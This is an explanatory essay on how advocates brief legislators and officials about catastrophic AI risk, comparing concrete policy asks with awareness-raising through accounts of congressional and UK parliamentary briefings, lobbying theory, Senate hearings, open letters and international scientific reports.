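# Concrete Policy Proposals or Awareness First: How to Brief Policymakers on AI Risk

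## What is the choice between a concrete ask and awareness-raising?

Since 2023, some advocacy groups and private citizens have briefed legislators and security officials, in meetings and in writing, on catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk that AI causes mass death, large-scale disaster or the permanent loss of human control. Some briefers bring a specific proposal, in the extreme case a bill ready to introduce. Others think officials can't judge any proposal until they understand the problem, so they use the briefing for awareness-raising, which means informing officials about a problem without requesting a particular policy.

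People on both sides of this choice mostly share the same fears about AI but disagree about what an official can use. A concrete proposal gives a busy office something to act on, but it may commit a government to a rule it later regrets. Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker on AI risk, raised this danger about early commitments. Awareness-raising avoids that danger, but the official may end up worried and do nothing.

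### A typical briefing

In Washington, the person being briefed is usually a staffer, who handles research, meetings and drafting for a legislator. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by the pseudonymous Orpheus and hath, describes some 50 to 70 such meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and the legislative director. In the UK, lawmakers more often attend themselves. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 introductory briefings by the campaign group ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and staffers alone attended the other 14.

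Estimates of how long a meeting lasts range from ten to 45 minutes. Research!America's *Hill Meetings 101*, a guide from an American group that lobbies for medical research, tells visitors to plan for ten minutes and expect fifteen at most. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for citizens who want to slow AI development, assumes about thirty. So does Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. The group saw most of the responsible staffers about once a quarter. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that ControlAI's British briefings run to 45 minutes.

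Orpheus would open by asking whether the staffer had questions. Usually the staffer preferred to listen first, so Orpheus introduced the Center, said the subject was global security risks from advanced AI, sketched a few regulatory ideas and then stopped. Some staffers wanted to hear more about extinction, while others asked about deepfakes or how the US could regulate without losing to China.

Briefers normally leave a document behind. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Face-to-Face with Congress*, which draws on surveys of congressional staff between 2010 and 2013, reports that 94% of House chiefs of staff found a summary of one or two pages somewhat or very helpful, while 18% said so of a document of five pages or more. AI briefers sometimes use handouts longer than two pages. The one for AI safety meetings in Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* has four, covering expert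 warnings, the growth of AI capabilities, incidents of misbehaviour and a policy framework. García Martínez noticed that British parliamentarians often ask to keep the newspaper articles that briefers bring.

Contact after a meeting is mostly by correspondence. PauseAI recommends immediately sending a thank-you message that repeats the request, sending another message after two weeks, and meeting again after four weeks or more. Most meetings lead no further. About a tenth of the offices that Orpheus visited were considering introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Only a minority of staffers kept sending questions, made introductions or wanted to work on proposals, and Orpheus credits that minority with most of the trip's effect.

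### A scale of specificity

An ask is the specific action a briefer requests, from signing a statement to introducing a bill. The *Meet with Lawmakers Toolkit* from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, also counts an offer to serve as an expert resource. By that definition almost every meeting includes an ask, so it is more useful to look at how much detail the briefer has settled in advance. Five steps cover the range of detail.

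1. Describing the problem. In the summer of 2023 senators held three educational briefings on AI, and then the first classified briefing on AI open to the whole Senate. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* gives the purpose as a better understanding of the policy choices.
2. Endorsing a statement. ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to put their names to a short text. It cites the experts and company heads who want the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority, warns that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By February 2026 more than 100 had agreed.
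3. Naming a policy idea. In September 2026 ARI (2026), the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, joined a coalition letter urging the Senate to require binding safety standards and independent evaluations of advanced AI. The letter leaves open which agency would set the standards, which models they would cover and what a violation would cost.
4. Specifying an agency, a number and a penalty. Green-Lowe's group proposed a small new government office with the power to block any model whose safety audit it found wanting. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, and groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster could sue.
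5. Handing over bill text. The same group wrote its scheme out as a model bill, meaning legislative text that outsiders draft and offer to lawmakers for adoption. It published the Responsible AI Act in April 2024 and a version meant to appeal more to Republicans a year later.

Even legislators can take a long time to turn a framework into a bill. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal issued a one-page framework for AI in September 2023 and, according to Green-Lowe, never published legislation that filled in the details. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King took eight months to get from a two-page framework to a bill, which covered only misuse related to weapons of mass destruction.

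A request's place on the scale doesn't depend on how drastic it is. A worldwide ban on superintelligence fits in one sentence and would upend an industry, while the duty on chip wholesalers includes an exact number and would add some paperwork. Briefers who call for "concrete" proposals sometimes mean strong ones, but a proposal can easily be one without the other.

Most real briefings combine the two approaches. Orpheus came with high-level ideas, including a licensing regime, and found that many staffers wanted to see draft legislation for it. ControlAI's British statement is mainly about the danger, but its last sentence includes a policy idea, binding regulation. Torres's handout is mostly about the problem and ends with policy, while *Cheat Sheet*, Torres's companion card for the briefer, advises, "You're building a relationship, not delivering a pitch and running." A 2026 guide for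 volunteers, *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, describes some high-level proposals as probably good but puts more weight on relationships and a steady supply of news. Even Green-Lowe, who had a complete bill, used meetings to explain the basic case, since many staffers had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Describing the risks without proposing a policy seems to be easiest for insiders such as the Senate's working group, whom nobody expects to ask for anything.

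### The usual asks

A reporting rule requires developers to disclose safety plans, test results or incidents to the government or the public. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) compares AI incident reporting to existing practice in aviation, and would let a regulator keep many of the reports confidential. The purpose is to learn where close calls happen. A reporting rule is one of the less demanding requests because the government does not have to decide in advance what level of safety is enough.

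An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Some developers already hire outside testers voluntarily. Green-Lowe objects that these testers have little bargaining power, because a company with no duty to hire them can rush them or show them only a preliminary version of the model. The effect of a mandate therefore depends largely on who does the testing and on whether the government can stop a release after a bad result or the audit only leads to a published report.

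A compute threshold determines who has to obey some other rule, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A law might cover every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Muehlhauser suggests a simple version defined in money, as the amount of computing that $1 billion could buy in 2023. Such a threshold is attractive because it spares small developers and confines the law to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

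Licensing requires a developer to get permission before acting. Muehlhauser would require one licence to develop a frontier model and another to assemble a very large number of advanced chips. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from December 2026, would require approval later, before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Since mid-2025, ControlAI has asked more than 100 members of Congress and staff for a global ban on developing superintelligence. A company could comply with the other asks and continue its work, but a ban would prohibit that work entirely, so the ban's effect depends on how the law defines what it forbids.

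### From few asks to many

For some years, briefers who wanted to bring policymakers a concrete proposal had few to choose from. In 2019, a writer using the name weeatquince made an early attempt to fill the gap by considering which safety practices from Britain's civil nuclear industry would carry over to AI. The proposals included an independent regulator staffed by technical experts, a shared record of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, and a minister responsible for the risk. The notes stayed private until December 2022, when weeatquince (2022) published them unpolished as *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety (written 2019)*. By then, weeatquince had grown wary of several of the proposals, including government funding for AI safety research.

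Funders were also unsure what to aim for. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation in the field, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that "it's difficult to know which 'intermediate goals' we could pursue", meaning goals such as a law or norm that would clearly raise the odds of AI turning out well. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, by Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the foundation, makes the same admission. In October and November 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. The resulting report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, describes limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. In those years, awareness-raising was partly a default because the field had few policies it was confident enough to request.

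Muehlhauser's list of April 2023 marks the change. Its twelve entries include export controls on frontier models, security features in chips, licences, independent testing, incident reporting, clearer liability and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly, but no bans. Some people in the field attribute the change to research finally maturing, and others to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had made officials curious and left them wanting suggestions. Muehlhauser mentions both analysis and demand, writing that many people had been asking for such ideas. But Muehlhauser knew of nobody who had worked out any of the ideas in enough detail for immediate use, and warned that any of them might prove harmful on closer study. Nearly the whole list sits at the third step on the scale of specificity.

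Proposals were slow to become more detailed after that. In August 2024, *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance practices, still opened by criticising earlier summaries for rarely going into practical specifics. Two years later, specific proposals were common. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Plans in the Senate included a "kill switch", which at least in name resembles the last item on Muehlhauser's list, and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills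 Cleared Committee this Summer*. A "plethora of legislative ideas" followed in October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

Because of this supply, a briefer in 2026 can bring bill text without drafting any, by supporting a bill that a member has already introduced. PauseAI's sample script, for example, includes a request that the office co-sponsor such a bill. A briefer who comes without a proposal therefore now needs a reason for doing so.

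### Having an ask and opening with it

Arguments about briefing tend to confuse whether to make a specific request with whether to open with it. The PauseAI and AGU guides both recommend making one, but at different points in the meeting. PauseAI gives five minutes to introductions and ten to the problem before the briefer makes the request. Briefers with no bill to support can, for example, ask the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues. AGU has the visitor make the request right after saying thank you and explain it afterwards. Someone who finds AGU's order too abrupt for a subject as unfamiliar as extinction can explain the problem first and still ask the member to support a bill.

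Survey evidence is easy to misread in the same way. In AdVanced Consulting's *What Makes an Effective Advocate?* (2003), 76% of the congressional staff who replied thought it better for constituents to request something specific, and 2% preferred a visit just to touch base. The figures are old, and the firm warned that its respondents did not represent all staff. The figures also show only whether staff want a request, not when they want it. One staffer who chose neither answer brought up the timing unprompted: "Just request something once I know who you are."

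A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez in the middle of an explanation to ask what to do about it all, and remarked that one could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". ControlAI already had an ask, its campaign statement, so the problem was timing. García Martínez then began mentioning possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

Awareness can also come first over the months of a campaign, rather than within a single meeting. ControlAI began in the UK by seeking signatures for a statement about the risk, then moved on to arguing for a ban on superintelligence as parliamentarians learned about the subject. Each meeting could include a request, while the campaign as a whole put understanding before policy.

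## Why do officials ask briefers what to do?

Orpheus and hath give four purposes for Orpheus's 2023 trip to Washington: to raise awareness of AI risks, to find out how congressional offices saw those risks, to learn what else about AI mattered to them, and to try out some ideas for regulation. Orpheus (first name Akash) was writing up those ideas for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Staffers kept asking for draft legislation, even though Orpheus had not come to promote a bill. Their requests are a reason to bring a concrete proposal, but an office can have several reasons for asking, and sometimes nobody there intends to use the answer.

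### The meetings of May and June 2023

Before leaving, Orpheus consulted ten to twenty people working on AI governance. The great majority had never talked to a congressional staffer. Most thought the plan was important but were unsure about it, several were in favour, and one prominent figure did not want Orpheus to go. Getting meetings was easy. A short mass email to staffers who handled technology got many replies, and Orpheus doubts that an email on another subject would have got as many.

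Orpheus met less disbelief about extinction than expected. Most staffers had no settled opinion, and some were already worried. They were glad to have someone answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. But they rarely made plans to act on their concern. Many were relieved that someone else was working on the problem and did not expect that they or their member of Congress would work on it.

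For those who did want to see a bill, Orpheus had only the comments written for the agency, which grew to more than twenty pages. Staffers introduced Orpheus to two members of Congress. Orpheus counted around four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who both cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill, and Orpheus valued these contacts most.

On a second trip, Orpheus would bring draft legislation, because staffers seem to take a visitor with a bill more seriously. Orpheus would also make much shorter comments and have a one-page handout from the start instead of from halfway through. Superintelligence and loss of control, which had been items in a longer list of threats, would get more time. Orpheus wishes the proposals had been more concrete and the account of the danger more direct.

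### Too little time and too little knowledge

The simplest explanation is that offices are short of staff. In the UK, García Martínez found that an MP usually has three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, while members of the House of Lords often have fewer and sometimes none. Hardly anyone on such a team has much time to study AI. Around 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chatbot for small tasks, and their staff knew only slightly more. One staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes. These figures are a briefer's impressions of people who had accepted a meeting, so they may not hold for Parliament as a whole.

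Time is just as scarce in Washington. APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026) profiles Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist who spent a year in the office of Representative John Garamendi. A light day had one or two meetings and a busy day had ten or eleven, of which a briefer on AI risk would get one. The office once met with every water agency in California in a single day. Between meetings, Nesselrodt summarized long reports for the congressman, who needed the conclusions quickly.

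Turning a concern into a bill also takes a lot of work. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes doing some of that work as a computer scientist on Senator Mark Kelly's staff. Wagstaff listed ideas for AI legislation, Kelly set the priorities, and a team developed the ideas. One of them, a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, became a bill that Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff arrived. Few offices have such an adviser, and the rest have to get their ideas from somewhere else. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which placed Wagstaff, had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings.

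Some ideas are easier for a staffer to use than others. Booth, in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, points out that five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine the technology companies that serve banks, while the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, cannot. The remedy is to give the agency that power. Staff of the Senate Banking Committee, where Booth worked, could understand this quickly and would know whom it concerned. Proposals about catastrophic AI risk are seldom this straightforward. Congress has no AI committee, as Orpheus notes, and a bill might go to any of several others.

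Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s, and lobbyists, companies and outside groups now fill the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff in AI policy, said in 2026 that staff keep telling him their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no further instructions. By then, concern about AI was no longer rare among members. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable that April at which each lawmaker raised worries, from federal workers sharing sensitive data with chatbots to pornographic images that use a real person's likeness.

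By then Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from, so staffers who still lacked direction were not short of proposals. An office that lacks time can use a finished proposal, but one that lacks knowledge needs somebody to explain the subject before it can tell whether the proposal is any good. Most of the offices in these accounts seem to have lacked both.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying works by persuasion or by trading campaign money for votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists mainly provide free labour. They supply policy analysis, head counts, drafting and speech material to legislators who share their aims, so those legislators can do more of what they already wanted to do.

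The theory assumes that legislators must work to influence policy, have limited time and staff, and care about several issues at once, some more than others. It also assumes that a lobbyist knows far more than they do about a narrow subject. In the model, an office divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. The possible divisions form its budget line, and its preferences determine which one it picks. Lobbying moves the budget line without changing the office's preferences.

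As an invented example, suppose a staffer works forty hours a week and spends four of them on AI, and a briefer's research saves the staffer two hours. If the staffer keeps dividing time in the same proportions, as the model assumes, only 12 minutes of the time saved go to AI and the rest goes to other subjects. A staffer who already spent half the week on AI would put a full hour toward it, five times as much.

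Outsiders can't introduce a bill or bargain with a committee, so their help is useful only if an office puts in effort of its own. For this reason, Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant, in which the outside help grows with what the recipient puts in. The help lets a staffer get more done on the issue for the same effort, which draws them towards it over other work.

This is discouraging for a briefer whose audience has no view yet. Hall and Deardorff call a legislator uncommitted if it is unclear whether that person favours or opposes progress on the issue. They predict that lobbyists will seldom approach such legislators, and that lobbying them will not make them more active. If so, most undecided offices would do nothing with a model bill. In this account, direct persuasion makes sense only when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the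 matter and the result is in doubt. Congress was nowhere near a vote on catastrophic AI risk in the spring of 2023. Under this theory, a briefer should therefore have looked for the few people who already cared, which is roughly what Orpheus came to value about the trip.

A new issue fits the theory less well than an established one. Hall and Deardorff argue that most legislators' positions are hard to change because so many influences have already shaped them, but few influences had shaped the staffers' opinions about extinction. Most offices could not become allies until somebody raised the subject. Hall and Deardorff partly allow for this, since they expect that if a campaign makes constituents care about an issue, a sympathetic legislator will work harder and a wavering one will perhaps change sides. A good briefing might do the same on a smaller scale, and in that case the explanation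 has to come before the free labour. Other researchers have found that lobbyists approach undecided legislators as well as friendly ones, and Hall and Deardorff offer their predictions for others to test.

They also assume that legislators can easily tell what a group wants and whether they want it too. That may be true of a group's broad aims, but an office that wants AI to be safe may not know whether licensing or liability would make it safer. An outsider who drafts for such an office is in effect choosing its policy. Companies can afford much more of this drafting than nonprofits can. Transformer reports that Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million on lobbying in 2025, on all issues including AI.

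### Three answers to Senator Kennedy

On 16 May 2023, while Orpheus was in Washington, Senator John Kennedy publicly asked three witnesses what Congress should do. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he first told them to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this might not stop Congress from regulating it harmfully, and that some people in the field could, intentionally or not, use it to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English.

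| Witness | Reforms proposed | Kennedy's response |
|---|---|---|
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Disclosure of training data and performance; continuous governance; rules for the riskiest uses; impact assessments | Repeatedly asked what she meant |
| Gary Marcus, AI researcher | A safety review before wide release, as for new drugs; an agency able to recall products; money for safety research | Praised the idea of a safety review |
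| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An agency to license work above a certain level of capability; tests for dangerous capabilities; independent audits | Asked him to send the details |

Kennedy met each of Montgomery's ideas with another question. When she mentioned transparency, he asked what it meant. He also asked who would do the governing and which rules she had in mind, and he finally wrote her answer for her, describing a law that allows some uses of AI and forbids others. He then warned Marcus, "please don't just use concepts." Marcus replied that before a company introduces something to 100 million people, somebody should have to look at it. Kennedy said, "I'm not sure I agree with it, but that's a good one."

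He was satisfied with little detail. Nobody offered a budget or bill text, and Altman didn't specify what level of capability would require a licence. The policy ideas were like those on Muehlhauser's list, stated clearly enough for a senator to repeat. The exchange is good evidence that briefers should bring a clear idea, though it gives little support for drafting a bill beforehand.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people. In WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, Will Oremus wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture, an industry's control of its own regulator, if officials simply hand over that control. Officials who ask for proposals will get them from whoever is present, often the companies.

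Tom Kalil used to put a similar question to visitors at the White House, where he worked under Presidents Clinton and Obama. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil (2022) asks the visitor to imagine a 15-minute meeting with a president who will call anyone on the planet if the visitor has a good idea. The visitor must explain the idea, name the people to call and say what the president should ask of them. Kalil used this exercise because many visitors told him that their work was important and deserved more attention, but some had no definite answer about what the administration should consider doing. Others had the beginnings of a good idea, but he had to ask many questions to draw it out. He also advises people to draft the documents an official would need to act.

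In Kalil's example, the president might call a company or a foundation, or sign an executive order. A briefer who meets security officials may likewise do better with a request that needs no new law. Even in Congress, a useful step can be small. According to APS News, Nesselrodt helped write amendments to the annual defence bill, and one on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons systems led to a Defense Department report to Congress.

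Kalil warns that the attitude he encourages can lead people to push a solution without reasonable evidence that it works, or to miss its side effects. His thought experiment also doesn't allow for the answer that nobody knows yet, which for years was the honest one for many people worried about AI. But a commenter on Orpheus and hath's dialogue believed that one person in AI safety had been gaining influence in government and gave up because the field had nothing to ask for.

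### Courtesy, filter or opening

When a staffer asks for draft legislation, the request may be only a courtesy. Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that people in these jobs are polite and will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. A commenter on the dialogue, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, was harsher, arguing that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into and that their staff are there partly to make as many visitors as possible feel heard. Asking for a document ends a meeting pleasantly and takes the office no work, while the briefer may spend weeks on the reply.

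Officials may also ask for a proposal to screen visitors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing the "Policy Readiness" of Ideas* explains that officials with little time are more likely to consider an idea if somebody has already thought about who would have to approve it, what evidence supports it, what might go wrong and whether the responsible agency could carry it out. A draft bill is a quick sign that the visitor has done this work, even if the staffer never uses it. A one-page brief, which Wagstaff recommends delivering in person if possible, could serve the same purpose. Questions about cost, opponents and supporters suggest that the official is screening. They are a better sign than compliments, though a staffer may ask them of every visitor.

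When there is a real opening, the office contributes something of its own. This follows from the matching-grant idea and fits what briefers have noticed. Some staffers sent Orpheus legislation that their offices were still drafting, and García Martínez counts introductions and offers to sponsor an event in Parliament as signs of real interest. A request for more material is a much weaker signal, unless someone in the office reads it and responds with objections or changes. Kennedy's request for Altman's details could have been any of the three. By 2026 he was planning his own AI bill, but it was for a "kill switch", which Altman had not proposed.

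Orpheus didn't count the requests for draft legislation or record which offices made them, so we can't calculate how many were openings. But most offices had neither the capacity nor the interest to take the lead on AI. Unless the requests came mainly from the roughly one in ten offices considering legislation, most must have been courtesies or filters.

Even a sincere offer may come from an office that can't do much. A bill normally has to get through a committee, where the chair can stop it and some member has to care enough to push for it. A briefer can find out early whether the legislator sits on a committee likely to handle the bill, and can send one page and ask for something small in return, such as an introduction to a colleague on that committee or a list of objections. If the office does what the briefer asked, drafting a bill for it is probably worthwhile.

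## What is the case for building understanding first?

A staffer can suggest a co-sponsor for a bill and list the likely objections without understanding the danger it addresses. People who favor building understanding first expect this to cause trouble, starting when the office chooses a remedy. Someone who thinks of AI risk as deepfakes and biased hiring software can't tell whether licensing developers would help more than labelling AI-generated images. Labels are cheaper and easier to explain, so they look like the better choice.

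A sponsor's lack of understanding also causes trouble in negotiation. Suppose a bill requires developers to have their models tested and lets an agency block a release after a bad result. Companies object to the blocking power, and the committee chair offers to pass the bill without it. The briefer is usually not there to explain why that power matters. A sponsor who already knows will resist or demand something equally strong in return, but one who merely liked the idea of safety testing will probably accept the offer and announce a success.

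Even a good bill needs people who will keep working on it. If it hasn't passed when a Congress ends, it lapses, and somebody has to introduce it again. Senator Romney retired in January 2025, within weeks of introducing the bill on weapons of mass destruction that grew out of his group's two-page framework. After a sponsor leaves, the issue survives only if colleagues or staff care about it for their own reasons. Staffers also leave and take their knowledge with them, so a campaign that relies on understanding has to keep repeating its briefings.

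### Advocates and honest brokers

Trust is another reason not to bring a bill, since an official may listen more openly to someone who isn't promoting one. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers of policy alternatives. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choice, often to a single preferred outcome, while an honest broker tries to clarify the options or add to them and leaves the choice to the official. American Scientist retells Pielke's example of a visitor from out of town who wants advice on where to eat. The advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant, while the honest broker provides information about all the restaurants.

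Pielke considers advocates fundamental to a healthy democracy, and some debates don't need an honest broker because rival advocates cover the options between them. But he objects to the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. *Devaluing Science*, a 2007 New Atlantis review of his book *The Honest Broker*, explains that if such advocacy leads people to see scientific findings as an extension of scientists' politics, the findings will count for less and less in policy.

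Pielke's idea of the honest broker supports awareness-raising less than it first appears to. Someone who describes only the danger isn't an honest broker, because they give the official no options to choose from. If they belong to a group that wants to ban superintelligence and visit an office "just to inform", they are close to being a stealth advocate. Pielke also expects stealth advocacy from people who call themselves science communicators and think no further about their role.

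An honest broker on AI would instead set out several policies, such as reporting rules, licensing, liability and leaving the industry alone, with the likely consequences of each. In a podcast from the University of Colorado (2023), Pielke said that policymakers sometimes "want to hear what they could do" rather than what experts want them to do. He thinks one person can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he would leave the role to committees with some authority. A briefer from a small advocacy group might find it easier to be a thoughtful partisan, who admits to serving particular interests and values but tries to help solve a shared problem. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* takes this role from Charles Lindblom. Such a briefer might say that the group favours licensing and then give the best case for liability.

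A briefer probably doesn't gain much trust by having no bill to promote. Most congressional staff in AdVanced Consulting's survey wanted a specific request, so making one doesn't seem to lower their trust in a visitor. Hiding a request is likely to damage trust more than making it openly.

### One sentence and a six-month pause

Two open letters in the spring of 2023 put both approaches before the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. In April the institute followed up with a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, which made seven recommendations:

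- require outside audits and certification
- regulate access to computing power
- set up national AI agencies
- make developers liable for harm
- prevent and track leaks of models
- spend more on technical safety research
- develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, where Orpheus was then working, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center deliberately left out policy proposals. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

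Leaving policy out also brought in more powerful signers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence but not the pause letter, whose proposal would have interrupted their own work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had called a pause unrealistic but signed the sentence. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, signed both.

Politicians used the sentence as an authority. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, quickly said his government was looking at it very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the UN's panel on climate change. ControlAI later built its British campaign statement around the same appeal. The sentence suited all of them because each could add their own policy to it.

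The laboratories did not pause. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signers, announced a new AI company that July. But the letter drew some definite answers. In April, a group of European parliamentarians working on the EU's AI Act replied by calling for a global summit on AI and promising rules for general-purpose models. When asked about the pause at the Senate hearing where Kennedy sought reforms, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

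People can accept, reject or negotiate a six-month pause, but they can agree that AI risk is a global priority without changing what they do. The company heads who signed the one-sentence statement carried on as before. The institute's seven recommendations got far less attention than the pause, but several, including audits and liability, reappeared in later proposals such as Green-Lowe's.

### Scientific reports without recommendations

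Governments took up the idea of an international scientific review at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) ruled out policy and regulatory recommendations from the start. The review, which Bengio chairs, became the *International AI Safety Report*. In its second and latest edition, from February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) keep to that rule and aim to bring together the evidence so that others can make informed policy.

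More than 100 experts guided the edition, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, among them China, India, Saudi Arabia and the EU. These four have very different approaches to regulation, so a recommendation to license developers would probably have started an argument about licences instead of evidence. A UN report of July 2026, prepared by 40 experts from 37 countries, left out recommendations for a similar reason. According to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, he and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, wanted the UN panel to stick to the evidence and avoid having its work politicised.

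Uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Anyone recommending a policy has to judge which danger is worse. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." But the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, which is a reason not to wait for complete understanding.

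The *International AI Safety Report* still covers policy at length. About fifty pages are on managing risks, roughly as many as on the risks themselves, and they cover company safety frameworks, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient. An official can learn from it what governments and companies could do, without being pushed toward any one measure. This is close to what Pielke wants from an honest broker, and a briefer can use the report this way in a meeting.

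Neutrality has not kept every government involved. The United States joined the agreement at Bletchley Park, but the 2026 edition does not list it among the countries that nominated advisers. The report also dates quickly. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had begun publishing updates between editions. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

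### The Senate's nine forums

The US Senate has run probably the largest trial of building understanding first. After the Senate's educational briefings in the summer of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and his three colleagues in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. The four senators moderated and invited every other senator, along with relevant staff. They wanted people who seldom met to challenge each other candidly, and the first forum put Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg in a room with union presidents and civil rights leaders.

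Catastrophic risk was a small part of this. One forum was about safeguarding against AI risks and another about national security, while the others dealt with subjects such as innovation, jobs, elections and copyright.

The group published its roadmap in May 2024. The senators set a specific target for federal spending on non-defence AI innovation of at least $32 billion a year, to be reached as soon as possible. They were less specific about risk, encouraging committees to "investigate", "explore" and "consider", and to work out what circumstances would justify mandatory testing before release. They also noted that people disagree about what artificial general intelligence is (roughly, AI as capable as humans across most tasks), and suggested that committees define it better, assess how likely and how dangerous it is, and then develop a policy.

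The $32 billion figure came from an earlier federal commission, so the senators could adopt it. On risk, the experts had offered competing schemes, some based on the amount of computation and others on how people use a system. The senators leaned towards rules based on what a system can do, but left the details to committees. The funding figure may have made it into the roadmap because it was ready to use, as a supporter of concrete proposals could argue, but also because money for innovation had fewer opponents than limits on companies. We can't tell from the roadmap which mattered more.

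*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a largely negative reception, with exceptions among industry figures such as IBM's chief executive. No broad AI law followed. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Schumer said that December that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away from more than a year of work after the elections. This is one party's account, but the mood in Congress had certainly moved from urgency to leaving companies alone. Schumer lost the majority a few weeks later. The largest attempt to build understanding was therefore as vulnerable to the loss of its sponsor as a bill would have been.

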